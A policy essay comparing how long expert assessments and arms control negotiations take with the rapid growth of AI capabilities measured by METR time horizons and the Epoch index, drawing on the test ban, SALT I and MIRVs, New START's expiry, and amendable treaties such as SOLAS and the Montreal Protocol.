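# Slow institutions and fast AI: multi-year assessment and negotiation cycles against the pace of AI progress

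## How assessment cycles, negotiation cycles and AI progress are measured

Governments that face a shared problem usually need to agree on the facts and on a set of commitments, and they have built different institutions for each. For the facts, they rely on scientific panels, whose experts review published research, without doing new research, and write a report for governments on what it shows, called an assessment. Diplomats negotiate the commitments, bargaining over a text until their governments will sign it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, usually takes six to seven years to complete a full report, and some arms control treaties took as long or longer to negotiate.

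Artificial intelligence (AI) moves faster than institutions that work in cycles of several years. In January 2025 the best AI systems could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 40 minutes. By November 2026 the best systems could do the same with tasks that take about a working week. Whether these institutions can keep track of AI depends partly on how one measures the two speeds, and neither is straightforward to measure.

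### Where the clock starts and stops

An assessment begins with a mandate and an outline, which set the questions the report should answer. The panel then picks authors, who draft chapters from published studies and revise them after comments from outside experts and, in some panels, governments. At some point in this process comes the literature cut-off, the date after which the authors can no longer consider new studies. The last step is sign-off, which differs a good deal between assessments. In the IPCC, governments agree every sentence of the summary for policymakers, a procedure known as line-by-line approval. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England, has no such step. For its second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sent early drafts to specialists, then a consolidated draft to senior researchers, companies,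 civil society groups and a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers kept full discretion over the content.

The assessment cycle runs from the start of work on one full assessment to its completion. It does not include what ministries and parliaments do with the report afterwards.

Negotiations are harder to date. Before formal talks open, governments can spend years sounding each other out and arguing over who should take part and what is on the agenda. This phase leaves few clear dates, so the negotiation cycle is measured from the opening of formal talks. Delegations then merge their proposals into a draft and trade concessions until they settle a text, and the cycle ends when the agreement is signed. This measure somewhat understates the delay that a government worried about AI would experience, because it leaves out the preliminary disputes.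 After signature, each state still has to ratify the treaty, that is, consent to it through its own constitutional procedure. The treaty enters into force once it has met the conditions written into it, often a minimum number of ratifications. This can take years even when diplomats finished the text in months, and it is measured separately because legislatures control it and negotiators do not.

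### Benchmark scores

The oldest way of measuring AI progress is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which a system's score is the share it gets right. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an October 2025 article by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, lists the gains since the first edition of their report came out that January. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%. On FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, it rose from about 10% to about 25%. Models released since then have far exceeded those scores. Once the best systems get nearly everything right on a benchmark, it can no longer be used to compare them.

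Benchmark scores are also a weak guide to performance in ordinary work. The same article noted that developers sometimes tune models to do well on benchmarks in ways that do not carry over, and that success rates in simulated customer service were still below 40%. More recent figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November 2026, a study of how the company's own researchers use coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with little supervision). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They handled 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs finished models.

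### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, devised a measure based on the length of the tasks a system can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. Unlike the share of correct answers, this measure is not capped at 100%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's human duration. It then runs the agent on every task six times and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the agent's chance of success to the human duration. If a task takes a human *t* hours, the fitted chance of success is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β sets how steeply the curve falls. The 50% time horizon is *h*, the human duration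 at which the fitted chance is one half. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter.

The time horizon is based on how long tasks take humans, though people often misread it as how long a system can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The even odds of success are an average across tasks of that length, and the odds on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

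The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the update's main figures from the news site The Information: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

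Estimates of the doubling time are imprecise. In January 2026, when METR (2026) replaced its set of tasks with a larger one, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, purely because the tasks were different. Estimates of long horizons are noisier still, since few tasks are that long and METR often has to estimate the human time instead of measuring it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The November update added longer tasks to deal with this.

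The bigger omissions are in the kind of work tested. METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers a computer can check. Most jobs are not like that, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The November update therefore included some work that calls for judgment. In one exercise models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR still rated newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

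The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap between tidy tasks and real work is large enough to discredit the extrapolations. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark data with what OpenAI and Google report about work inside their own companies. The projection for 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses: his projection runs through a different index, Anthropic may be well ahead of the companies with data to share, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible. But the 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks also suggests a large gap, with a 50% horizon of perhaps a few hours on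 OpenAI's own work, compared with a working week on METR's tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the acceleration at Anthropic

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that an old model and a new one can be compared even when the tests that suited the old one are too easy for the new one. How fast the best scores rise matters more for measuring the pace of progress than any single score.

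Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up since 2023 and found strong evidence that it had, in both the ECI and the time horizon. The best fit used one straight line for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and another for all other models. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast.

An index built from benchmarks doesn't measure what the benchmarks miss. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the institute's standard for employees, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the index.

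A version of the ECI is also the basis for the most discussed claim about AI's pace in late 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's internal version of the index have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true overall figure were nearer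 1.3 or 3.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself, which now does part of the research, but calls that judgment substantially uncertain. It is more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute (the computing power spent on training models) as the explanation (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

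If the estimate is right, researchers must be getting well over twice as much done. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, gives the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve two to three times as fast for the product to grow twice as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the efficiency speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because the easy ideas are found first, but stresses how uncertain it is.

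Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. Unreleased models make that argument hard to sustain, but an assessment panel that reviews published research would not have seen them.

### How old the evidence is: a worked example

Cycle length matters to policymakers mainly because it affects evidence age, the time between a report's literature cut-off and the day someone uses the report. If the cut-off falls *c* months before publication and editions appear *T* months apart, evidence age rises from *c* months on publication day to *c* + *T* months just before the next edition. The average is *c* + *T*/2 months if people consult the report evenly over that period.

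If the time horizon doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(age/*D*) over a given evidence age. The first value for *D*, 4.4 months, comes from the October 2025 article by Bengio and colleagues, which reported a rise from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to over two hours in August, a tripling in seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives nearly the same doubling time, 135 days. The second value, 3.6 months, comes from METR's latest figure.

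The table compares an annual report whose literature cutoff is two months before publication (*c* = 2, *T* = 12) with a report published every seven years whose cutoff is seven months before publication (*c* = 7, *T* = 84).

| Report and moment of use | Evidence age | Growth in time horizon, *D* = 4.4 | Growth in time horizon, *D* = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual, publication day | 2 months | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
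| Annual, average age | 8 months | 3.5 times | 4.7 times |
| Annual, just before the next edition | 14 months | 9.1 times | 15 times |
| Seven-year, publication day | 7 months | 3.0 times | 3.8 times |
| Seven-year, average age | 49 months | about 2,250 times | about 12,500 times |
| Seven-year, just before the next edition | 91 months | about 1.7 million times | about 41 million times |

The bottom rows are an illustration, not a forecast, because there is no reason to think a trend observed over a few years will hold for seven more. Multiplying a 40-minute horizon by 1.7 million gives a task of more than five hundred working years, which nobody could test. The rows do show that the choice of *D* hardly matters for a long cycle. Greenblatt puts the longer-run doubling time at around 210 days, or 6.9 months. Even at that slower pace, the horizon grows about 140-fold over the seven-year report's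 average evidence age, and only a little more than twofold over the annual report's.

The annual report is also out of date by late in the year, when time horizons are at least nine times longer than those of the systems it describes. The formula understates the delay because it assumes the evidence is new on the day the literature closes. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model, sometimes takes much longer to publish, and skips some models. Studies of how AI affects jobs or productivity take far longer.

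Many findings stay accurate for longer. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues still described capabilities as "jagged", meaning that leading systems excel at hard tasks but fail at some seemingly simple ones, and METR's and Epoch AI's results from November 2026 fit that description. If Naam is right about real work, a labour ministry may also find that the horizon relevant to its work is growing much more slowly than METR's. A panel could reasonably revise some chapters more often than others.

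### The pacing problem and the evidence dilemma

The worry that technology advances faster than people can oversee it is much older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma of control. Society can easily change a technology's course while it is young, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive.

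The tendency of law to lag behind the technology it governs is usually called the "pacing problem", a name that comes from the American legal scholar Gary Marchant. He and his co-editors used it in a 2011 volume on emerging technologies and the law. Marchant attributed the lag to legal frameworks built on a static view of technology and to the slowing of the legislatures, regulators and courts that could update them. On this account, the gap might widen even if technology stopped accelerating.

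The International AI Safety Report applied Collingridge's idea to AI and called it the "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 edition that policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly writes in its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, that governing AI requires scientific evidence, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

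Even fast institutions would face Collingridge's dilemma and part of the problem of keeping up with AI. A panel that published every month would cut the evidence age to almost nothing, but it could still review only finished studies, and research on AI's risks is slow to emerge. Its reports would be current about what AI systems can do but much less so about the harm they cause.

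## 1958 to 2011: how long arms control talks took and what changed during them

Some of the best-known arms control treaties took longer to negotiate than the six to seven years the IPCC usually needs for a full report, but others took far less time. The table lists ten negotiations, with the negotiation cycle measured from the opening of formal talks to signature.

| Negotiation | Subject | Talks opened | Signed | Negotiation cycle | Entered into force |
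|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | October 1958 | August 1963 | 4 years 9 months | October 1963 |
| Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) | Long-range missile launchers, missile defences | November 1969 | May 1972 | 2 years 6 months | October 1972 |
| SALT II | Long-range missiles and bombers | November 1972 | June 1979 | 6 years 7 months | Never |
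| Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) | Troops in central Europe | October 1973 | No agreement; talks ended February 1989 | 15 years 3 months | – |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons | 1980 | January 1993 | About 13 years | April 1997 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF) | Land-based missiles of medium range | November 1981 | December 1987 | 6 years | June 1988 |
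| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | June 1982 | July 1991 | 9 years 1 month | December 1994 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty (CFE) | Tanks, artillery and aircraft | March 1989 | November 1990 | 1 year 8 months | November 1992 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All nuclear tests | January 1994 | September 1996 | 2 years 8 months | Not in force |
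| New START | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | May 2009 | April 2010 | 11 months | February 2011 |

Half of these negotiations lasted six years or more. INF and SALT II took about as long as an IPCC report. START I, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the MBFR talks took clearly longer, and MBFR ended without an agreement. The other five each took less than five years, and four of them took less than three.

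Less famous talks were usually quicker. Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, compiled data on 43 arms control negotiations between 1945 and 2010. About three-quarters ended within four years, with or without an agreement, and the longest lasted 17 years. Of those still going after four years, only about half produced an agreement within the next six. The dataset excludes talks without the United States and talks among more than 55 states, and it gives an agreement on avoiding incidents at sea the same weight as SALT II. It is therefore a better guide to how long talks usually last than to how long an ambitious treaty takes.

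Some of the short cycles also look longer when the preliminaries are included. President Lyndon Johnson proposed strategic arms talks to Moscow in January 1967, almost three years before SALT opened, as Kieninger (2016) recounts in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*. The CFE talks followed nearly two years of bargaining over their mandate, as well as the long, unsuccessful MBFR talks. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention looks shorter, at about nine years, if counted from 1984, when the Geneva disarmament conference moved to full negotiations on a text.

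Even the fastest of these talks would be slow compared with AI progress. If the time horizon of the best systems keeps doubling every 3.6 months, METR's latest figure, it will grow about eightfold in the eleven months New START took and more than 300-fold in the two and a half years SALT I took. How much that matters depends on whether the progress affects the terms under negotiation. Technical change during the test-ban talks mostly did not affect the terms, but during SALT I it did.

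### The test ban and the Moscow talks of July 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on a test ban in Geneva on 31 October 1958. That summer, scientists from both blocs had agreed that a worldwide network of monitoring stations could police a ban. Within months, data from new American tests showed that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. Inspectors would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor to find out what had caused it, but the Soviet government regarded foreign inspectors as spies. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union was offering no more than three.

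Events outside the conference made things worse. France, which was not taking part, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the resulting dispute wrecked a summit in Paris. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing after a pause of almost three years, and the United States soon did the same.

In August 1962 the Americans and British proposed a draft treaty that avoided the inspection problem by leaving out underground tests. Each side could detect explosions in the air, in space or under water from outside the other's territory, so the draft needed no inspectors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected it. The Cuban missile crisis began two months later, and on 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban of this kind.

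Averell Harriman for the United States and Lord Hailsham for Britain began talks with the Soviet side in Moscow on 15 July, and the negotiators initialled a treaty on 25 July. In those eleven days they set aside a Soviet proposal for a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, agreed on a right to withdraw, and found a way for states that did not recognise each other to join the same treaty. Ministers signed it on 5 August.

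Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet arms control negotiator, concludes from this in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations* (Sokov, 2025) that delegations should keep meeting even when they are getting nowhere, because the politics can change suddenly and the deadlocked talks then provide something to agree on. That seems right about 1963, but the negotiators finished in eleven days because they gave up on the question that had held them up for over four years. Both superpowers went on testing underground for decades, and diplomats did not complete a ban on all tests until 1996.

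It also helped that the 1962 draft was still current. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere was as easy to detect in 1963 as in 1958, and the fallout was just as harmful, so the negotiators could take up the draft again as soon as their leaders wanted a deal.

### MIRVs and SALT I

The strategic arms talks were less fortunate. Early long-range missiles carried one warhead each, so the number of missiles was a reasonable guide to how much they could destroy. In the 1960s the United States developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which allow one missile to release several warheads, each aimed at a different target. MIRVs added firepower cheaply and could overwhelm the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow.

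The first MIRV flight test took place on 16 August 1968. SALT was about to begin, but Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia that month, and Johnson could not go ahead. Richard Nixon then won the presidential election and let Moscow know that he would not be bound by any agreement Johnson might still reach. According to Kieninger, the new administration did not open talks until November 1969. Between August 1968 and June 1969 the United States ran seven MIRV flight tests with its Minuteman missile and scheduled 21 more for the following year. The first Minuteman missiles with MIRVs entered service in June 1970, seven months into the negotiations.

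The timing mattered because a MIRV ban was easy to verify only at the start. Satellites and radar could follow flight tests, but once a country had tested the design enough to rely on it, nobody could tell from outside whether a missile in its silo carried one warhead or several. A ban would then have required inspectors at missile bases, and the Soviet Union would not admit them.

Many people in Washington understood this. Gerard Smith, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the SALT delegation, proposed in 1969 that the two sides "stop where we are", with no more launchers, no ABM systems and no MIRVs. In March 1970 a State Department memorandum, *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (Spiers, 1970), argued that a MIRV ban with very low levels of ABM would serve American security best. The Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling for a halt to new strategic weapons deployments.

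Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted to keep MIRVs, which they saw as a way to regain some of the country's lost nuclear superiority. Nixon would not let Smith present his plan. To satisfy Congress, the White House offered a MIRV ban in April 1970, but on terms it expected Moscow to refuse. The American offer covered testing and deployment and required on-site inspection, but it left out production so that the United States, which had already tested MIRVs, could go on stockpiling them. The Soviet reply covered production and deployment, with no inspections, but it left out testing because the Soviets still had to test theirs.

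A member of the American delegation later told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that the delegates had asked Washington to let them add a ban on production, to see whether the Soviets were interested. The White House refused. Senior Soviet officials told the same delegate that they believed their government would have accepted a ban on MIRV tests, even though it would have left the United States ahead. Kissinger believed Moscow was not ready for one. Nobody made the offer, so we can't know who was right.

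Slow diplomacy was partly to blame. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation whom Kieninger cites, thought Johnson would have been willing to propose a complete ban on MIRVs and ABMs if the talks had opened in autumn 1968. The fifteen months between the first test and the first session therefore did real damage. But Johnson's military chiefs and defence secretary also opposed a ban, and there was still time for one in 1969, when Nixon decided against it. Faster talks would have given supporters of a ban a better chance, but they would not have changed the minds of the people who wanted the weapon.

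Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences, and a five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and on submarines. The Soviet Union could keep about 2,350 launchers and the United States about 1,710. The Interim Agreement did not limit warheads, and Nixon's staff used this to defend the lower American figure. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 on the Soviet side.

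The advantage was short-lived. In 1974 the Soviet Union began to deploy its own MIRVs on larger missiles, and it then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. In *The Past and Future of Bilateral Nuclear Arms Control*, Woolf (2023) notes that the number of warheads on both sides' long-range missiles kept rising until the mid-1980s. Each side had more than 10,000 warheads on its missiles and bombers before treaties reduced the numbers.

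MIRVs also undid much of what the launcher limits were supposed to achieve. Both sides wanted to be sure that neither could destroy the other's missiles in a surprise attack. An attacker aiming two warheads, to allow for misses, at each of the 1,054 American missile silos of 1972 would need 2,108 warheads. With one warhead per missile, that would take 2,108 missiles, well above the roughly 1,600 land-based launchers that SALT I allowed the Soviet Union. With eight warheads per missile, the number Smith's agency had predicted in 1969 for the largest Soviet type, it would take 264, well within the limit.

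The Department of Defense's history similarly describes how a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could have destroyed the best American land-based missiles. American submarines at sea would have survived to retaliate, so the country was less exposed than this might suggest. Still, each side now had a stronger reason to fire first in a crisis, the opposite of what the negotiators had intended.

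Negotiators later tried to correct the omission. SALT II, signed in 1979, set a separate limit of 1,200 on launchers for missiles with MIRVs and restricted how many warheads each type could carry, but it never entered into force. START I was the first treaty in force to cap warheads, at 6,000 a side, which it counted by assigning a fixed number to each type of missile. It took effect in December 1994, more than 26 years after the first MIRV test. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never entered into force. New START went back to a simple ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads and let each side distribute them as it liked.

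### What used up the time

Arguments over verification held up other talks besides the test ban. The MBFR delegations spent years disputing how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had in central Europe, because Western estimates were more than 150,000 above the Pact's own figures. The Soviet position on verification changed in 1986, although inspection methods were much the same as in the 1970s. The new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, declared that verification would no longer stand in the way of agreements, and the INF Treaty, signed the following year, let inspectors into missile bases.

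Governments also tied arms control to other conflicts. Nixon wanted Soviet help in leaving Vietnam and made progress in SALT depend on it, although Moscow had only limited influence over North Vietnam in the peace talks. In spring 1972, when a North Vietnamese offensive threatened the Moscow summit, he considered sacrificing the agreements, but he signed them while the war was still going on. According to *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter on the SALT delegate Paul Nitze, Nixon and Kissinger cared less about the details of a deal than about having one before the election campaign.

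At other times one side left the talks. The Soviet Union broke off the INF and START talks at the end of 1983, when the United States began stationing new missiles in western Europe, and returned in March 1985.

Elections could delay talks as much as walkouts. The State Department's documentary history of SALT I devotes a chapter to the nine months of American preparation before the talks, much of it taken up by disputes over MIRVs and ABMs. SALT II ran through three presidencies. Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on its outline in November 1974, but Ford's officials disagreed over the terms. Jimmy Carter then reopened the outline in 1977 by demanding deeper cuts, which the Soviet Union rejected. Wheeler (2006), in *International Security Negotiations*, remarks that the hardest bargaining is sometimes between a government's own departments, or with Congress.

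Governments sometimes delayed talks deliberately. The Soviet Union stalled Johnson's proposal for strategic arms talks because it wanted to catch up before accepting any limits. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, acknowledges in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* (Gottemoeller, 2020) that governments sometimes have to build weapons before they can reduce them. A country that is behind in AI but catching up might reason the same way, and better diplomatic procedures would not speed it up.

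Some treaties entered into force within months of signature, and some never have. The Partial Test Ban took two months and was in force by October 1963. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications and took more than four years. Its parties can now update its lists of chemicals without renegotiating it. START I was delayed because the Soviet Union collapsed within five months of signing it, and arrangements had to be made with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, where many of the weapons were. CFE set equal ceilings for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but the Warsaw Pact no longer existed by the time the treaty entered into force. Carter withdrew SALT II from the Senate after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. The Comprehensive Test Ban requires ratification by all of 44 named states, and several still haven't ratified it thirty years after it opened for signature.

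### Whether politics or complexity caused the delay

Most of these causes are political, and Sokov thinks politics is the main explanation. He points out that Washington and Moscow negotiated in all but about five of the years from 1969 to 1991, but in only about five from 1992 to 2025. He thinks they still shared an interest in arms control after the Cold War but lacked the will to pursue it.

The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, takes the other view. In September 2026 he said a successor to New START was so complex that it would need "very lengthy, meticulous, and expert-level negotiations", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026). The argument has some force, because a treaty that limits warheads has to specify what a warhead is, how inspectors count it and what happens when a country converts a missile or a bomber to another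 use. A country could use an error in any of these rules to cheat.

Nelson found no sign, though, that more complicated agreements took longer to negotiate, as they should have if complexity were the main cause of delay. Negotiations that combined limits on weapons with transparency measures such as inspections and exchanges of data did not last longer than the rest. This is weak evidence, because there were only seven such negotiations and the data give durations in whole years, but the individual cases also suggest that complexity was not the main cause. Verification stopped being an obstacle when Gorbachev decided that it should. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, which had been proposed less than two weeks earlier, he and Reagan came close in two days to agreeing to abolish all nuclear weapons. They failed because Reagan would not accept limits on his space-based missile defence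 programme.

For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts and found that technical work on definitions and verification usually begins years or even decades before formal talks do. The drafts then sit until there is a political opening. This explains why some of the treaties in the table were negotiated so quickly. New START's negotiators could draw on START I's definitions and fifteen years of inspections under it, and Harriman and Hailsham had a draft from the year before. When politics made an agreement possible, this earlier work determined how much the diplomats could settle before the opportunity passed.

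For AI, that is encouraging only if the technical work is still valid when negotiators can use it. The proposed ban on MIRV tests made sense in 1969 but was useless by 1972, because the Americans had finished testing and the missiles were in their silos. Nelson suspects that proposals on conventional weapons are more likely than those on nuclear weapons to become outdated before anyone agrees to them, because the technology changes faster. Five of seven negotiations on conventional weapons succeeded, compared with 16 of 20 on nuclear weapons, but the difference is too small to prove much. Experts who prepare rules for AI, or for the autonomous weapons that governments have discussed since 2014, would have to keep revising them in case an agreement became possible.

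### New START expires without a replacement

After signing New START, the quickest treaty in the table, the United States and Russia went about ten years without negotiating another. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev had expected deeper cuts to follow when they signed it in 2010, but Woolf records that talks on another treaty did not begin until 2020, and that six months of them produced nothing. In February 2021 Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended New START by five years, the most its terms allowed. Working groups on a possible successor made modest progress the following winter, until the United States broke them off over the invasion of Ukraine. When Washington wanted to resume in 2023, Moscow refused. Russia also suspended its participation in New START that year, though it promised to respect the treaty's limits.

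In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the offer did not include verification. Donald Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and for the first time in decades no binding agreement limited the world's two largest nuclear arsenals.

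Part of the American case for letting New START expire was that it no longer suited the weapons countries had. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the administration wanted a new agreement to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including shorter-range ones and new kinds of long-range system, and to address China's growing arsenal. Roger Wicker, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said negotiators had written New START in "a bygone era", according to Bloomberg Government's *End of US-Russia Nuclear Pact Inspires Limits on New Weapons* (2026). China replied that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage and that the United States and Russia should cut first.

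On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons together for the first time, in an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen, and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the United States, Russia and China, with Britain and France, have held a dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. Ten months after New START expired, negotiations on a replacement had not begun.

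## 1974 to 2020: treaties that can be updated without being renegotiated

Critics of New START thought it had become outdated. Some other treaties guard against this with a built-in revision rule, which lets the parties change technical limits or lists without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty. The treaties on ship safety, the ozone layer and chemical weapons each have one. The rules differ mainly in what a government can do about a change it dislikes.

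### Ship safety: silence counts as consent

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets rules for how merchant ships are built, equipped and run. Under its 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the member governments had formally accepted it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted amendments in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, but none ever received enough acceptances, according to *Conventions*, IMO's guide to how its treaties work. An amendment could fail without any opposition, because even a government with no objection had to put the text through its own ministries and perhaps its parliament, and it lost little by waiting. Each new member also raised the number of acceptances needed.

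In 1974 governments wrote a new convention that included all the stranded amendments and introduced tacit acceptance, which reversed the default by counting a government's silence as consent. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopts an amendment by a two-thirds vote, and IMO sends it to every party. The amendment counts as accepted after two years, which the committee can shorten to one, unless more than a third of the parties object or the objectors own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. It takes effect six months later, but governments that objected in time do not have to apply it. Tacit acceptance covers only the technical parts of the convention, and changes to the main articles still need explicit acceptance.

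Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. But governments decided that they did not want changes too often, and IMO's *Guidance on Entry into Force of Amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014) restored an earlier practice of bringing amendments into force together, once every four years. The first date was 1 January 2020, and amendments had to be adopted at least 18 months before it. An amendment adopted just after that deadline would not take effect until January 2024, five and a half years later. The committee can make exceptions, for instance after a serious accident that is likely to happen again on other ships.

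Governments wanted fewer dates to plan for, presumably because shipyards and maritime authorities have to put each new rule into practice. Governments that want to move faster can apply new rules early on their own. For example, the committee adopted rules in June 2025 on how pilots board ships. These take effect in January 2028, but IMO's *Voluntary Early Implementation of the Amendments to SOLAS Regulation V/23* (2025) lets governments apply them sooner.

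### The ozone layer: adjustments that bind everyone

The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. The original text required developed countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. When the treaty was signed, scientists had not yet settled what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica, and research aircraft were flying into it that month to find out. Nobody could be sure that halving was enough, so the negotiators included a quick way to tighten the limits.

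Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol* lets the parties "adjust" the size and timing of cuts in substances it already controls. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must first seek consensus, but if they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after the UN formally notifies governments. No parliament has to ratify it, and a government that objects can avoid it only by leaving the protocol.

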